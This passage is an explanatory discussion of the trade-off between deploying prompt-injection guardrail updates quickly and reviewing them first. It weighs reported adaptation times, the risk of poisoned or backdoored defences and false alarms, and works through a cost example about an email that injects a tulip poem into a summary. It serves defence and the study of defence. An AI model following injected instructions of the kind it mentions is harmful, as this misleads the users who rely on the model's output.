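Fast updates matter because attackers can keep using a weakness until the defender closes it. Ming and colleagues report that SESG adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months it closed 14 of 15 new threats, about seven a month, compared with the three or four a month that Sangfor's staff had managed before. These figures come from the developers, but the time saved is large enough to matter even if they somewhat overstate it.

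The case for review is that a fast system also spreads its mistakes quickly. Huang and colleagues argue that a defence cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoned data all at once. Their experiments make the conflict plausible but do not prove it unavoidable, and their result with Meta SecAlign suggests that better components could ease it. Reviewers can still miss a subtle backdoor, and Bolloju warns that automated testing reports more false alarms than a team can easily sort through.

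A hypothetical company can compare the two costs. An attack succeeds ten times an hour, and a review takes 24 hours, so waiting allows 240 more successful attacks. Releasing the update at once carries a 5% risk that it is too broad. If so, it will block 600 legitimate requests an hour for the six hours before rollback. The expected number of blocked requests is

0.05 × 600 × 6 = 180

The company should probably release the update immediately if each attack steals money, but it should wait if each one adds a tulip poem to an email summary and the blocked requests are for medical appointments. The survey similarly recommends stricter release rules for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

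A company can also respond in two stages. The guardrail developers release signatures, which are narrow patterns for known attacks, much faster than new detectors. In the florist's case, the company could block that one email within minutes and review a general rule about instructions in email the next day.
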